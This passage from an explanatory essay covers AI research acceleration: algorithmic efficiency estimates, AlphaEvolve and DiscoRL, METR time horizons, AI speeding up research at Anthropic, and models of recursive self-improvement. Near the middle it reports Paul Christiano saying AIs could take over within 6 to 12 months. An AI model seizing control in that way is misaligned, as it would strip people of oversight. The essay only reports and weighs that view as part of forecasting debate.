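So most of the measured progress seems to need large computers. Ho and colleagues had considered this possibility and judged the effect negligible. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the yearly rate also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers have no new ideas but keep using bigger computers to build larger "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word. Compared with an LSTM, these models seem to become 63% more efficient each year. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so measured against that baseline there is no growth.

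The study has clear weaknesses. Its largest model had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 rests on a long extrapolation. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues found, though better training data could explain some of the difference. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, which by one estimate equals another tenfold gain. Still, it is the more direct evidence, because it tested individual changes instead of inferring progress from dates. It suggests that big ideas come rarely and irregularly, and that the smooth yearly trend mostly reflects growth in computing power, so the trend can't be used to predict when the next big idea will come.

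### Algorithms that machines found

Machines have also begun to find algorithms. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) needs a working program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models propose changes to the code, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method.

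AlphaEvolve also made a piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. That gain is useful but small, because if algorithms improve threefold each year, the field as a whole gains 1% about every three days.

DiscoRL went further and searched for a learning rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes in its behaviour. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in 2025. They made the rule itself a neural network and worked like this:

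1. Many agents play Atari games and learn by following the current rule.
2. The program calculates how a small change in the rule would have affected the agents' scores.
3. It adjusts the rule in the direction that raises the scores, and the agents continue with the new rule.

On 57 Atari games, new agents using the finished rule did better than agents using any published human-designed rule, including DeepMind's own MuZero. Their average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, was about 14 times that of a human tester. The rule also beat the published methods on a separate set of games not used in the search. The search took only about as much play as three ordinary experiments on the Atari games.

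A few months earlier, Byrnes had said in an online discussion that people had designed every large-scale learning algorithm through research, and that blind search had never found one. DiscoRL is a partial exception because nobody wrote its learning rule. The search that found the rule was not blind, since it followed calculated improvements, and people chose the network, the games and the method of calculation.

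The most famous machine-found algorithms of 2026, OpenAI's methods for multiplying matrices and for the Fourier transform, matter more to theory than to training models. More practical evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who report that AI systems generally beat people at well-defined optimisation problems in AI research, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. These systems still fail at complicated debugging most of the time. Anthropic also compared its models' choices of what to do next in a project with its researchers' choices. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

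### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by timing skilled people on a large collection of tasks, mostly in software. METR (2026) wrote in January that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

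On AI research tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They did worse at tasks that take judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had similarly found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts.

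Long tasks are also hard to time. In the collection that METR used in January, people had attempted only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and METR estimated how long the rest would take.

Data from inside AI companies show much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures put the 50% horizon at around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

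Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same comparison at a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. At that rate, agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's data predict tasks 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, and METR has estimated that such experts can be up to ten times faster than the people it tests. The rest is probably because real work is messier than test tasks. Naam adds that the length of tasks agents could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. He is right that METR's hours don't transfer directly to a company's research, but a success rate that doubles in seven months on tasks of several hours is still fast progress.

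### Has AI already sped up AI research?

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 studying the pace of AI research. According to Infobae's summary, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain it.

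Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also notes that its measure covers only tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam suggests that some of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending could explain much of it.

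A twofold speed-up would still be more than many people expected so soon. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective computing, which combines better algorithms with more hardware, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Anthropic measured something different, so its result does not settle that question, but it makes the low estimates look too low.

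### One jump or many steps?

Byrnes thinks an important algorithm is still missing, and he doesn't expect its discovery to show up in trends like these. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he guesses that once the new method does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research would turn it into a superintelligence. He argues that people can start businesses and go to the moon without help from a wiser species, so a machine that learned as people do could acquire each skill by itself, without anyone collecting training data for every new job.

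Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known argument for gradual progress in a 2018 essay. He argued that someone would probably build a slightly worse system before anyone built an extremely capable one, because many people are trying and the worse one is easier to build. The weaker system would already be valuable, so it would attract money and change the economy before the better one existed. Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

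Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when someone could have found them years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The chain reaction is the best example, since a pile of uranium releases little energy until each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split. Suitcase wheels are a poor comparison with AI because no industry was spending billions of dollars to find them.

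The transformer offers some support to each side. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this single idea, published in 2017, cut the computing needed at that year's scale by a factor of about 77. But its early versions wrote clumsy text, and the public took little notice until after years of improvement, as Christiano's argument predicts. The reduction was also much smaller in small models, so a new learning method could look unremarkable in its first tests and turn out to be very powerful at scale. Researchers without large computers might miss it. This dependence on scale would reduce the warning people get, but it also counts against Byrnes's expectation that modest hardware would be enough.

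One reply to Byrnes argues that cheaper computing might lead to a new method soon, even if language models stall. It estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, less than a sixtieth of the number used to train GPT-4. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the reply forecasts a price of around $30,000 within five years. A university department could then afford to test a learning method on the scale of a human life, and to repeat the test when it failed. The reply adds that cheap computing alone doesn't justify more than about 25% confidence in human-level AI within ten years.

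The best gaming card sold in 2025 performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, so Byrnes's single card would take 48 years to perform 3 × 10²³ operations. A few thousand cards could finish in days if the work could be split among them. A single card would be enough for fast training only if the missing algorithm needed much less computing than the estimate for the brain.

Gradual progress can still be fast. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was coming very soon and that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls this timescale an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. Christiano and Byrnes can therefore both expect fast change, but they disagree about whether weaker systems will show people what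 is coming.

### Naam's levels

If AI takes over the research, whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Naam modeled this in two blog posts that Gwern quotes. In the simplest version, designing a system of intelligence I takes I² units of work, and the work a designer can do is proportional to its intelligence.

A level 1 team has just built a level 2 system. That took 2² = 4 units of work, so a designer of level I can do 4 × I units.

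1. The system of level 2 can do 8 units, enough to design a system of level √8, or 2.83.
2. The system of level 2.83 can do 11.3 units, enough for level 3.36.
3. The system of level 3.36 can do 13.5 units, enough for level 3.67.

The steps keep shrinking, and the levels settle at 4. A system of level 4 can do 16 units of work, which is exactly the amount needed to produce another system of level 4.

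Naam's better-known figure is that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. This assumes a different starting point, where a level 1 team can do only 1 unit of work. A level 2 AI could then do 2 units and design a system of level √2, or 1.41, which is 71% of 2. But under that assumption, the team could never have built the level 2 AI.

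Naam observes that almost any difficulty that grows faster than intelligence itself makes the levels converge. That is true of the model, but the place where they converge varies enormously:

| Work needed to design level I | Where the levels settle |
|---|---|
| I³ | 2.83 |
| I² | 4 |
| I^1.5 | 8 |
| I^1.1 | 2,048 |
| I | Never, because each level is double the last |

Nobody has measured the exponent, and levelling off at 2,048 would hardly reassure anyone.

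Gwern objects that Naam's model keeps resources fixed, while a capable system could obtain more computers. Naam acknowledges that the model leaves out general hardware improvement. If the available computing doubled with each generation, and the work a designer can do doubled with it, the I² model would give levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, with no limit. In the model, every designer also starts from nothing, although real researchers build on earlier findings.

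### Which value separates runaway from levelling off?

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied an economic model of knowledge accumulation to AI. The crucial quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of computers, each doubling of software efficiency would let those computers run twice as many AI researchers. If r is more than 1, the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress stays exponential.

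If twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 25 days | 2 days |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 2.4 years |
| 0.4 | 32 years | 5,800 years |

Eth and Davidson judged from past software progress that r could well be above 1. Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers everything in the table. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 because efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. The estimates are so close to the dividing line of 1 that small errors in the data can put them on either side of it.

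AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much more research gets done as models improve. They measure models' capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

- Tripling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
- If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if those 7 points at least triple the research effort. That takes a gain of about 15% per point.
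- Anthropic's models gained 16 points after February 2025, and by spring 2026 its engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out at 9% per point.

At a return of 9% per point, the 7 points multiply research effort by only 1.9, so the loop weakens with each round. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also think the return per point has been rising.

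Their result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which they take to be a factor of 3 a year. With the highest estimate they list, a factor of 10, and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below the 9% they calculate. That combination is probably too generous, because research effort has also grown faster recently. Still, it shows that nobody can yet use this evidence to rule out a runaway or confidently predict one.

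Several things could weaken the loop as it speeds up. About 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and extra AI researchers may help little without more computers to test their ideas. If better algorithms help only at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a fixed stock of computers would also limit the gains from those ideas. AI may also improve some parts of the work much more than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and further progress depends on the other. METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

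Cunningham and colleagues expect any early acceleration to be narrow. AI would improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that runs fast, and more slowly at everything else. An AI that could plan for any goal would need the other skills too, because nobody can quickly check a plan to fill a desert with factories. But Cunningham and colleagues note that a system built only to raise test scores might come across a method that learns from far fewer examples, which is close to the discovery Byrnes expects.
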